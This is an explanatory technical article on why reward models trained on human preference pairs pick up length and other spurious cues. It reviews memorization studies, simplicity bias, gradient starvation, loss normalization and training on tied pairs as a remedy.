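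In COMMUNITY, the models did unusually badly on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people's English and topics were not noticeably different, but almost all of them came from a second round of recruitment, so Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the models memorized something peculiar to that group.

The models favored longer and more complex answers on unseen pairs, and they memorized the cases in which a shorter answer had won. The researchers measured this by fitting a small network to the features of each pair and computing Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. On PRISM, measures of length and complexity contributed an average of 0.36 to the prediction for unseen pairs and 0.15 for seen ones. On COMMUNITY, the figures were 0.20 and 0.10.

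A separate analysis of recurring differences between answers in PRISM gave similar results. In the pairs that the models got right without having seen them in training, the preferred answer tended to be long and neutral and to do what the user asked. In the most memorized pairs, the preferred answer was brief, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling results on both measures often concerned controversial political topics, where the better answer may depend on the reader's views.

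The evidence is weaker than this account suggests. On COMMUNITY, the number of tokens slightly favored the longer answer on unseen pairs, while the number of sentences slightly favored the shorter. Even on PRISM, length and complexity features alone explained almost none of the variation, which is hard to reconcile with their large contribution in the full analysis. They may matter only in combination with other features.

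A larger effect of length on unseen pairs than on training pairs does not prove that the models overuse length, because a calibrated model that memorized exceptions in the training data would show the same difference. Most of the features that Verhoeven and colleagues measured also had larger effects on unseen pairs.

### Do the two studies agree?

The studies agree that pairs are easier for reward models when the longer answer won. Even after several epochs, Singhal and colleagues' models still confidently favored the longer answer in many training pairs where the shorter one had won, whereas Verhoeven and colleagues' models memorized most such pairs. Singhal and colleagues' models probably memorized less, since their accuracy on unseen pairs had not dropped significantly after five epochs, while that of Verhoeven and colleagues' models fell after the first. The studies used different datasets,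 base models and losses, any of which could explain the difference.

The word "easy" also means different things in the two studies. For Singhal and colleagues, an easy pair is one with a large model margin, while for Verhoeven and colleagues it is one on which the person had a strong preference. These can differ widely. In the PRISM results, the models' predictions on unseen pairs barely depended on how strongly the person felt, so a pair that is easy for a person can be hard for a reward model, and vice versa.

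Defining easy pairs by the model's margin also makes the argument circular. A model that favors length will be confident when a much longer answer wins, so such pairs will look easy whether or not they taught it that preference. Human ratings avoid this problem, but Verhoeven and colleagues trained on random subsets of raters and never compared a model trained on strong preferences with one trained on weak ones. Both analyses find only associations. The only direct test of where the preference for length comes from is the training on undecided pairs, which suggests that a reward model can learn to favor length without easy comparisons, at least on WebGPT. Why a model picks up length so readily, but not signs of quality, depends on how networks learn simple and complex features.

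## Why would training favor simple cues over quality?

Training changes the weight on a cue faster when the two answers differ more on it and when it predicts the label more reliably. Length differs a lot in nearly every pair, while a right and a wrong answer may differ by one word, so a reward model can learn length first even if quality predicts the labels better. In experiments on toy data and images, networks have failed to use a complicated signal that predicted the label perfectly because a simple one was almost as good. No study seems to have shown this failure in a reward model. Length also predicts preferences only weakly, so on its own it probably can't stop a reward model from learning quality.

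### The first training step

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding its length and its quality, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. In every pair, the answers differ by 3 units in length and 0.5 units in quality, and the two cues are unrelated. The longer answer wins 56% of the time, and the better answer wins 70% of the time.

At zero weights, the model gives each answer a 50% chance. A pair in which a cue points to the winner therefore pushes that cue's weight up by half the size of the difference, and a pair in which it points to the loser pushes the weight down by the same amount. The average pushes are

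$$\text{length: } 0.5 \times 3 \times (0.56-0.44) = 0.18, \qquad \text{quality: } 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.70-0.30) = 0.10.$$

| | Length | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the labels | 56% | 70% |
| Weight after one step of size 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Contribution to the margin after that step | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Contribution once training is complete | 0.24 | 0.85 |

A larger difference between the two responses on a feature produces a larger update to that feature's weight, and the weight is then multiplied by the same difference. Length's sixfold advantage in size therefore becomes a 36-fold advantage in its contribution, which easily outweighs quality's better predictions. With Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each weight's step by its recent gradients, the first step would change both weights equally, but length would still contribute six times as much.

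After this one step, the model gives the longer answer a 63% chance of winning, compared with 56% in the labels. This exaggeration comes from too large a step, and the next step would overshoot in the other direction, to a length contribution of −0.11. With steps a tenth as large, the length contribution settles near 0.24 within a few dozen steps and never exceeds it. Quality needs about 55 steps to contribute as much as length, and until then the model picks the longer answer in every pair. Quality takes more than 500 steps to get within 5% of its final value.

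So if the cues are unrelated, a model that learns slowly gives quality too few points without giving length too many. But if good answers tend to be long, it can give length too many points as well. Suppose labelers care only about quality, and the better answer is the longer one in 65% of pairs. Longer answers then win 0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 56% of the time, as before. The model again learns to give length about 0.24 points, but the correct final value is now zero, because length doesn't help predict the labels once the model can detect quality. If training stops early, the model matches the label baseline for length but exceeds the best-predictor baseline.

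### Networks that ignore a better signal

The model in this example always learns quality eventually, but networks with hidden layers may not. Standard training tends to find simple rules, which researchers call simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to measure how strong this bias is.

In one dataset used by Shah and colleagues, each example has 50 numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates them. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to predict the class perfectly. To see which numbers a trained network used, the researchers shuffled their values among the examples. Shuffling the simple first number reduced the network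 to guessing, while shuffling all 49 others had no effect on its predictions. When the researchers removed the first number, the same kinds of network learned to use the others and reached 100% accuracy.

They found the same pattern with images that combined a handwritten digit and a photo. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them classified 95.4% of photos correctly when trained on photos alone.

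Shah and colleagues' most relevant result for reward models comes from a dataset in which the simple signal was worse than the others. They added noise to the simple number so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of the other numbers, now with seven bands, still predicted all of them. The networks again used only the simple number and got 94–95% of new examples right, and trying many combinations of training settings did not help. Their accuracy on the training examples was 98% to almost 100%, so they had apparently memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning one of the better signals. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models similarly memorized pairs in which the shorter answer had won.

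The bias depends partly on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), which also used digit-and-photo images, reports that changing only the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, could make a network rely more on either part of the image. With enough training steps, however, the networks relied mainly on the simple part.

### How a fitted cue weakens the error signal

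Gradient starvation is one explanation for why a network might never learn a better signal as well as a simpler one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a broader theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) for networks trained with the logistic loss, which reward models also use.

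A pair of answers has less effect on training as the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer. The gradient with respect to the difference in scores has a magnitude of 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when the preferred answer leads by 3 points. Once an easy cue has produced that lead, the pair teaches the model about a tenth as much about the other differences between the answers, including quality.

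Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with points from two classes on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the classes slightly apart, so that one coordinate was just enough to separate them, the network ignored the other. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard remedies for overfitting did not change this.

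Their formal definition concerns the end of training, not its speed. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the fully trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

which means that strengthening one feature permanently weakens the response to the other. They prove that this happens when two features overlap in the training examples and one is stronger. The proof assumes a very wide network that behaves like a linear model, only slight overlap, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

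Once a reward model has learned an easy cue such as length, the gradient for learning other cues can shrink. Suppose the easy cue agrees with the label in a share $a$ of pairs, and the model has fitted it perfectly. The average probability the model gives to the wrong outcome is then $2a(1-a)$, down from 0.5. The gradient for an unrelated cue that the model has not yet learned therefore falls to $4a(1-a)$ of its original size.

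| Easy cue agrees with the label | Margin it earns | Push left for an unrelated cue |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.24 | 99% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 88% | 1.99 | 42% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 19% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4% |

A cue that is right 56% of the time removes only about 1% of the training push toward learning quality, because a model that relies on it is still wrong often enough to leave plenty of error to learn from. By contrast, the simple signal in the experiments of Shah and colleagues was right at least 95% of the time. Several easy cues together could weaken the push more. If length, formatting and a particular chatbot's style jointly identified 80% of winners, they would remove 36% of it.

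Some preference datasets contain a very strong easy cue. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training two language models with DPO. In 88.1% of the pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, only one answer had a reasoning block. That model reached 98.5% accuracy on held-out pairs after 14% of one pass over the data, and most of its later training steps had almost no gradient. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the same cue separated only 1.3% of pairs, and accuracy settled at 92.6%. Gradient starvation would produce this pattern, but the accuracy figures don't show whether the smaller model learned less about quality.

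Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs instead of large weights. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to add $\frac{\lambda}{2}(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})^2$ to each pair's loss. This stops an easy cue from making the model so confident that the error disappears. On celebrity photos in which hair color was associated with gender, spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the rarest group, blond men, from 40% to 83%, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. In a digit task with misleading colors, accuracy rose from 24% to 68% on a test that reversed the colors, but the researchers had chosen the settings using that test.

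The remedy does not make a network unlearn the easy cue. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. They consider it harmless for a network to learn to follow the arrows, but once it has, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. They also point out that starvation can help by keeping a network from fitting weak features that are really noise.

### Pairs that look alike inside the model

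The sizes of 3 and 0.5 in the two-cue example were assumptions. In a real reward model, these sizes depend on how far apart the network places the two answers. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) study this distance directly in *When Distance Distracts*.

In the last layer, which turns the network's internal values $h$ into a score, one pair pushes the weights with a strength of

$$\big(1-\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})\big)\,\cdot\,\lVert h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\rVert .$$

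How much the model learns from a pair of answers depends on the prediction error and the distance between the answers' internal representations. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper limit with the same two factors. If the representations are nearly identical, the model learns little from the pair even when it ranks the answers wrongly.

One example has two short programs for finding a number's largest prime factor. They are identical except that the correct one checks whether each candidate factor is prime, while the wrong one checks the original number. A person who knows the language can see that the wrong program fails, even though the two differ by only one letter.

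To separate the effect of prediction error from that of representation distance, Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same margin, which kept the prediction error almost constant within each group. The gradient still grew steadily with the distance between the two answers' representations. On RewardBench, the Reasoning pairs, which include many pairs of programs, had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Safety pairs, where one answer typically refuses and the other complies, were much farther apart.

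Their normalized loss, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its distance:

$$-\frac{\mu}{\lVert h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\rVert+\epsilon}\,\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is a running average of the distance, which keeps the overall size of the loss stable, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Xie and colleagues trained reward models from two small language models on two sets of 80,000 pairs. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench with the ordinary loss and then with the normalized one.

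| Base model and training data | Reasoning | Chat Hard | Average of all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% → 80.7% | 40.4% → 39.8% | 72.3% → 73.6% |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% → 76.9% | 49.9% → 49.8% | 75.2% → 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% → 80.7% | 73.4% → 73.5% | 78.6% → 80.1% |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1% → 74.6% | 78.3% → 78.7% | 80.3% → 81.5% |

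Reasoning improved by 3 to 8 points, and a repeat with five random seeds gave a gain of about 5 points. Part of the gain may come from steadier training in general. Gradient clipping, a standard method that limits the size of each update, gave about half the gain in the one setting where the researchers tried it.

These experiments do not measure reliance on length. Scores barely changed on Chat Hard, where a polished answer to the wrong question competes with a correct one. The closest evidence is from RM-Bench, where accuracy rose from 29.5% to 32.5% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style and fell from 84.6% to 83.8% when the correct answer had it. The model relied slightly less on style, but it still got more than two thirds of the hard comparisons wrong. With only one model per loss, a 3-point change could be chance.

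Whether the distance factor is a distortion is also debatable. The moment-matching condition contains the same difference between the two answers, so removing the factor changes what the model converges to, not only how fast. Under the normalized loss, the model reproduces an average that gives more weight to pairs with similar representations. This could weaken a preference for length, if longer answers win less often in those pairs, or strengthen it. Xie and colleagues also note the risk of giving more weight to near-duplicate answers with arbitrary labels.

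### When more data changes which cue wins

The amount of training data can also decide between a simple cue and a complicated one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the information needed to correct the rule's mistakes. For $N$ examples, the expected total length in bits is

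$$L(\text{rule}) + N \times (\text{average bits per label, given the rule}).$$

The number of bits needed to describe the rule is fixed, while the number needed to encode the labels grows with the data. A more complicated rule that predicts better shortens the total description only when $N$, the number of labels, exceeds the extra bits needed to describe the rule divided by the bits it saves per label.

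For the two cues above, encoding a label takes 1 bit without any rule, 0.990 bits if you know which answer is longer, and 0.881 bits if you know which is better. As an invented example, suppose the length rule takes 20 bits to describe and the quality rule takes 10,000. Counting the bits for both the rule and the labels, the length rule gives a shorter total than no rule after about 1,900 pairs. The quality rule gives a shorter total than the length rule only after about 92,000 pairs, more than many preference datasets contain.

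Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where networks had to tell small digits from large ones and color was also associated with the label. They estimated how hard each rule was to learn by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up the extra errors the networks made while learning it. By this measure, a simple rule is one that a network learns from few examples. They then predicted how much data a network would need to switch from color to shape. Across many versions of the task, including some with other features, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

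More data did not always help. When the researchers added watermarks that revealed which part of the dataset an image came from, networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit's shape, while those trained on more data learned the watermarks. With enough data, a reward model could similarly learn the habits of particular chatbots or groups of raters.

The theory compares rules that use entirely separate features, but a reward model can use length and quality together. The theory also assumes that training eventually favors the better rule, whereas *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) states that reliance on spurious features can persist even with unlimited preference data.

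### Does any of this happen in reward models?

Most of the direct evidence comes from artificial tasks. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic images because features are hard to define elsewhere. Text has the same problem, since nobody can say how many cuts are needed to separate a helpful answer from an unhelpful one. Some theories assume the conclusion, such as *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), which takes as a premise that language models learn shortcuts much more easily than chains of reasoning.

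Evidence from real images is stronger. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks such as classifying tissue samples and fabrics. Networks relied mostly on a few coarse patterns, such as shading, although fine detail predicted the class better. Removing the coarse patterns raised accuracy by up to 10%, even on test images from the same source as the training data.

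Unlike most of these networks, reward models start as trained language models, which may already represent much of what makes an answer good. Marty and colleagues argue that this should make complicated rules easier to learn. Pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will use those rules, since Şirin and colleagues found that pretrained image models could also rely on coarse patterns.

No published study seems to have tested for gradient starvation in a reward model. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the term for a different problem, in which all sampled answers to a prompt get the same reward and so provide no gradient. Verhoeven and colleagues say it is a priority to study how the Bradley–Terry loss affects what reward models memorize.

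The balancing experiment of Singhal and colleagues is the closest test of whether learning length keeps a reward model from learning quality, and its results do not support that explanation. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple signal, their networks learned the complicated ones. But the reward model trained on length-balanced WebGPT pairs did little better than guessing, so a weak quality signal is a more likely obstacle there than length. The test pairs still favored longer answers, however, so the model may have learned more than its accuracy suggests.

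A proper test would vary only the strength of the length cue. Developers could pair correct answers with copies that contain one inserted error, then lengthen some answers so that the correct one is longer in 50%, 56%, 80% or 95% of the training pairs. They would train the same reward model on each version and test it on pairs of equal length. If starvation occurs, accuracy on these test pairs should fall as the length cue gets stronger, with almost no loss at 56% and a large one at 95%. If the model trained on the 50% version also fails to detect the errors, the length cue can't explain the failure.

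Developers could test whether quality is merely slow to learn by measuring, at each checkpoint, how many points the reward model adds for padding and subtracts for an error. A delay would disappear with further training, while starvation would leave the penalty for errors below that of the 50% model. Such tracking is practical, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) follows how reward models score individual words during training, and *DynaCF* (2026) measures how sensitive a reward model is to surface rewrites as it trains. Repeating the runs with a penalty on squared margins would then show whether preserving the error signal improves error detection.

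## Would unlimited preference data remove the exaggeration?

Unlimited preference data would remove errors due to chance, but the reward model would still put weight on length where length helps predict quality that the model can't detect directly. If labelers care only about quality and the model can detect all of it, more data should bring the weight on length to zero. A 2026 theorem that seems to imply otherwise does not apply to labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model on quality alone. Where weight on length remains, a different kind of data, such as pairs of equally good answers, can reduce it.

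### Quality seen through noise

Suppose labelers care only about quality, and the reward model detects quality with some error, perhaps because it can't check facts. For a pair of answers, let $q$ be the gap in quality and $\ell$ the gap in length, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $r$. The model observes $x = q + e$, where $e$ is random error with variance $t$. The best linear prediction of $q$, $w_x x + w_\ell \ell$, leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with both $x$ and $\ell$, which gives two equations:

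$$(1+t)\,w_x + r\,w_\ell = 1, \qquad r\,w_x + w_\ell = r.$$

The solution is

$$w_x = \frac{1-r^2}{1+t-r^2}, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{rt}{1+t-r^2}.$$

The table shows the weights for a correlation of 0.3.

| Error variance $t$ | Weight on observed quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| No quality signal | 0 | 0.30 |

The model puts weight on length even though length has no direct effect on the labels. The second equation also gives $w_\ell = r(1-w_x)$, so the weight on length never exceeds its correlation with quality, which is the weight it would get if the model could detect nothing else. With the Bradley–Terry loss and normally distributed gaps, both weights change but their ratio stays the same.

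As in the example of the battle dates, this model exceeds the isolated-cue baseline but matches the other two.

More data of the same kind would barely change the weights. For small margins, the standard error of the length weight is about $2/\sqrt{N}$ points, or 0.02 for 10,000 pairs and 0.002 for a million. If one unit of quality is worth one point to labelers, 10,000 pairs are enough to distinguish a weight of 0.16 from zero, and a million would only make the estimate more precise. A neural network has far more to learn than two weights, so extra pairs could help it detect quality better, which would reduce $t$. For example, they could help it spot a common programming mistake, but not verify a claim about an event it has no record of.

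### A theorem about spurious weights

Moya and colleagues analyze DPO for a model whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features. Their analysis includes an ordinary reward model with linear scores as a special case. They call the features that determine an answer's quality causal and the rest spurious. They solve for the weights that training reaches with unlimited data when margins are small enough to treat the logistic function as a straight line.

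Their result is easiest to read with one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length. Let $\mu_q$ and $\mu_\ell$ be the average amounts by which winners exceed losers in quality and length. Let $v$ be the mean square of the quality gap and $c$ the average product of the two gaps, and scale length so that its gap has a mean square of 1. The weight on length is then

$$w_\ell = 2\Big[\underbrace{\Big(1+\frac{c^2}{S}\Big)\mu_\ell}_{\text{mean bias}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{c}{S}\,\mu_q}_{\text{leakage}}\Big], \qquad S = v - c^2.$$

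The mean-bias term is nonzero if winners tend to be longer than losers ($\mu_\ell \neq 0$), and the leakage term is nonzero if length and quality tend to go together ($c \neq 0$). According to the theorem, if either $\mu_\ell$ or $c$ is nonzero, the weight on length is "generically" nonzero too.

The formula contains only averages over the training distribution, so the number of pairs doesn't affect it. The researchers therefore split a model's loss after deployment into two parts. Estimation error shrinks as the training data grows, but shift error remains because it comes from weights the model would learn even with unlimited data. A spurious weight does harm only if the cue's relation to quality changes after training. Reinforcement learning can change that relation, since a language model can learn to write longer answers that are no better.

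### The two terms can cancel

The theorem seems to imply that a reward model will favor length even if labelers care only about quality and the model observes quality perfectly. To check, suppose the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model on quality alone, with weight $w$. For small margins, winners then exceed losers by $\mu_q \approx wv/2$ in quality and by $\mu_\ell \approx wc/2$ in length. Substituting these gives

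$$w_\ell \approx wc\Big(1+\frac{c^2}{S}-\frac{v}{S}\Big) = wc\,\frac{S+c^2-v}{S} = 0.$$

With $w = 1$, $v = 1$ and $c = 0.3$, the mean-bias and leakage terms are both 0.165, so they cancel. The cancellation does not depend on the straight-line approximation. With the full logistic loss, a score based on quality alone reproduces the labelers' choice rates exactly, so the best fit gives length no weight.

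Observation error prevents this cancellation. An error variance of 1 raises $v$ to 2 but doesn't change $\mu_q$, $\mu_\ell$ or $c$. The mean-bias term becomes 0.157 and the leakage term 0.079, so the weight on length is 0.16, as in the table above.

The theorem is correct, because "generically" allows for exceptions. Moya and colleagues' proof excludes exact cancellation as a measure-zero case, which averages picked at random would almost never produce. But the averages in preference data aren't picked at random, because the same labelers' choices determine both $\mu_q$ and $\mu_\ell$. The terms cancel whenever those choices follow the Bradley–Terry model on quality alone. This is also the most natural way to satisfy the researchers' assumption that changing a spurious feature alone doesn't affect preferences.

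The formula still helps in interpreting data. Suppose longer answers are better on average but win only half the time, so $c$ is positive and $\mu_\ell$ is zero. The weight on length is then negative. This is correct if the model measures quality well, because labelers must dislike length itself to cancel the advantage in quality.

One set of the paper's simulations tests the theorem with correlated causal and spurious features and simulated labelers who followed the Bradley–Terry model on the causal features alone. Over 15,000 training steps, the size of the spurious weights rose past the predicted value, then gradually fell but remained above it at the end. The researchers attribute the mismatch to margins that had grown too large for the straight-line approximation to hold.

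Slow training may also explain the remaining weight on spurious features. With 10,000 pairs, the estimated spurious weights should end up close to zero, but not exactly zero. If the correlation was 0.75, as in another of the paper's experiments, the slowest-learning combination of weights would need roughly 10,000 steps to get two thirds of the way to its final value. The runs may have stopped while the model was still shifting weight from the spurious features to the causal ones.

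The paper's other simulations are weaker tests. In the main linear setup, the labels depend on all the features, including the spurious ones, so a model that gives weight to the spurious features is learning what the simulated labelers prefer.

The experiment on deployment error is harder to explain. Its labels depend only on the causal features, yet accuracy settled just below chance when the researchers reversed the cue, even with 50,000 training pairs. With that much data, a cue that only correlates with quality should have almost no weight. The researchers limited the total size of the weights, which would make the model spread weight across correlated features. This alone should not let the cue outweigh quality. Perhaps the simulated cue followed the labels, including their random part, which quality can't predict.

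### What keeps weight on length

Even with unlimited data, a reward model would give length some weight if labelers value length for its own sake or if the model measures quality imperfectly. It would also do so if length is correlated with some part of labelers' quality judgments that the score can't represent. A fixed penalty on large weights has a similar effect, because moderate weights on both quality and length incur a smaller penalty than one large weight on quality.

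Even with unlimited data, a reward model can also keep giving weight to length if length never varies separately from quality. Moya and colleagues give an example of a linear reward model in which a spurious feature always changes together with a causal one. The simulated labelers give the causal feature a weight of 0.1 and the spurious one a weight of 0. Any two weights that add up to 0.1 fit the comparisons equally well, and training that starts from zero gives each feature 0.05. Collecting more of these comparisons wouldn't show which feature matters. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that no feature is an exact combination of others.

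Their neural-network experiment is a case of imperfectly observed quality. Each of ten causal features equals quality plus noise of the same size. A spurious shortcut equals six times quality plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.15. The researchers scrambled all the features through a fixed random network, trained a second network on 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, and tested it on pairs in which the spurious features pointed the wrong way. Accuracy stayed at about 25% no matter how much data they used.

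If the noise in the ten causal features is independent, averaging them reduces its variance to 0.1. The shortcut's correlation with quality is above 0.999. Under the formulas for noisy quality, the best predictor therefore gives the shortcut a weight of about 0.99 and the averaged causal features less than 0.01. More data brings the network closer to this predictor, which fails when the shortcut reverses. The experiment shows that more data doesn't help when the shortcut measures quality better than the causal features do. Length is a far weaker signal, since the longer answer wins only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons.

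The paper's language-model experiment used DPO to train Llama 3.2 1B to choose the better of two invented hotels for a traveler. A hotel's quality depends on price, distance, star rating and amenities, and the label always marks the better hotel. Seven other attributes, such as building age and lobby size, don't affect quality, but in the 5,000 training pairs they tracked it with a strength of 0.99. The model chose correctly in 92% of new pairs where the seven attributes still tracked quality this way, 74% where they were unrelated to quality, and 64% where they pointed to the worse hotel.

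The experiment used a fixed number of hotel pairs, so its results don't show whether more data would help. The labels contain no noise, and a model that could calculate each hotel's quality from the text would not need the other attributes. A small language model may do this calculation badly, which acts like observation error, or it may need longer training.

Models don't always rely on a strong cue, even when it appears in most of their training data. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant cues, such as a date or a particular word, to the correct answers in 10% or 90% of the training pairs. They trained Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or KTO, which learns from answers individually labeled good or bad. Going from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy,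 but on math problems DPO and KTO models did about as well or slightly better. On questions about a document, supervised models were usually more accurate than DPO and KTO models. The experiment varied how common the cues were, not the amount of data, but it shows that the type of task affects whether models rely on a cue.

### Training on ties

Tie training, the remedy that Moya and colleagues propose, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. Developers label the winner of each tie at random, or include the pair twice with opposite labels, and train with the usual loss. For a tie with margin $m$, the loss averaged over both labels is

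$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. The force that pulls the margin toward zero is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. It is 0.06 at a margin of 0.23 and 0.38 at a margin of 2. Training on the 50% labels that WebGPT used for ties has the same effect.

Because the two answers have the same quality, training can reduce the margin only by reducing the weight on the features that differ. This pressure stops when the margin reaches zero. By contrast, the artificial pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added always labeled the answer with the cue as the loser, which can push a model into penalizing the cue.

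Under the paper's assumptions, if a share $a$ of the training data consists of ordinary pairs, tie training multiplies the size of the spurious weights by at most

$$\frac{a}{a+(1-a)k},$$

where $k$ is the variance of the cue gap in ties divided by its variance in ordinary pairs. With 30% ties, the factor is 0.70 if the cue varies as much in ties as in ordinary pairs ($k = 1$), and 0.32 if its variance is five times as large. In the noisy-quality example with $t = 1$, ties that consist of an answer and a padded copy would reduce the weight on length from 0.16 to 0.05 at $k = 5$. The weight on observed quality would barely change. Some weight on length remains because the ordinary pairs still favor it.

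For the hotel task, the researchers built ties from pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality, giving one hotel the best values of all seven irrelevant attributes and the other the worst. They compared these with weaker ties, in which the attributes followed the small remaining difference in quality. Ties made up 30% of the training data in both cases. The table shows the share of correct choices on each test.

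| Training data | Cue as in training | Cue unrelated to quality | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With weaker ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Raising the share of high-contrast ties from none to half increased accuracy on the reversed test from 64.1% to 86.4% without lowering it on ordinary pairs. The first 10% of ties accounted for 11.4 points of that gain.

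In the last row of the table, accuracy is lowest with an unrelated cue. This is odd because, if the model had one overall preference for or against hotels with better irrelevant attributes, that figure would fall between the other two. Perhaps the ties, which set all-good attributes against all-bad ones, taught the model to ignore that contrast but not to ignore mixed attributes.

In the neural-network experiment, making 25% of the pairs ties raised accuracy on the reversed test from about 25% to about 70%. The gain appeared only with larger datasets, because with few pairs, chance errors were a bigger problem than the shortcut.

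### Choosing which ties to train on

Collecting and training on ties takes effort, and some ties help more than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya et al., October 2026) first trains a model on ordinary pairs, then estimates how much each candidate tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. The estimate combines the strength of the tie's push, $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$, with its direction. A tie can also increase this reliance, because spurious features are correlated and a push against one can affect the others.

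The full estimate requires the slope and curvature of the training loss, which take a lot of computation for a large model. A faster rule uses only the scores and picks the ties with the largest margins, whichever answer the model favors. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score, but a large margin between equally good answers means that something other than quality is affecting the score. The researchers prove that this is the best rule based on margins alone when changes are small and cue gaps are normally distributed.

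They tested both rules on a new version of the hotel task and on pairs of safe and unsafe answers with added emoji. The safe answer always won. It usually had more emoji than the unsafe answer in training, and fewer in the reversed test. With 500 ties, accuracy on the reversed test was as follows.

| Task | Ties picked at random | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
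| Emoji | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Random selection needed more than 750 ties to match what the margin rule achieved with 300 on hotels and 500 on emoji. The resource-intensive estimate did about as well as the margin rule on hotels and slightly worse on emoji.

The researchers caution that ties could raise accuracy on a reversed test for the wrong reason, by pushing a model to favor less of the cue. They therefore also tested models on pairs in which the cue was unrelated to quality. In a simulated linear model, training on all 500 available ties raised accuracy on such pairs from 71.0% to 81.1%. Accuracy on pairs like the ordinary training data fell from 86.0% to 84.2%, because the model relied less on a cue that did help predict the labels, as in the noisy-quality example.

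Picking ties by margin may work less well on real data. In these experiments, the researchers made each tie by changing only the irrelevant features of an answer, so the two versions were equally good. If people instead judge which answers are equally good, the ties with the largest margins will include pairs where the reward model's scores reflect a real difference that the people missed. Neither paper tests tie training on ordinary human preference data.

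### Is this just changing the dataset?

One objection is that tie training avoids the problem instead of solving it. If a model relies on length because length predicts the labels, then adding pairs in which length doesn't predict them just gives the model better data. Moya and colleagues present the method as a change to the data, so the dispute is mainly about how practical it is. Their best answer is that developers don't need to know which cues are spurious. Someone has to suspect length before balancing a dataset by it, but a varied set of ties can weaken many cues at once, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as those cues differ within some of the ties.

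Training on ties depends on labelers recognizing when two answers are equally good. If labelers favor length themselves, tie training preserves their preference. Suppose they value 100 extra words as much as 0.2 points of quality. They will call two answers tied when one is 100 words longer and the other is 0.2 points better, and the reward model will learn the same trade-off from that label. Tie training can correct a model that relies on length more than its labelers do, but it cannot correct the labelers' own bias toward length.

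Padding answers to create ties has the opposite problem. In the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time, so a 50% label would still overstate how much they like the longer version.

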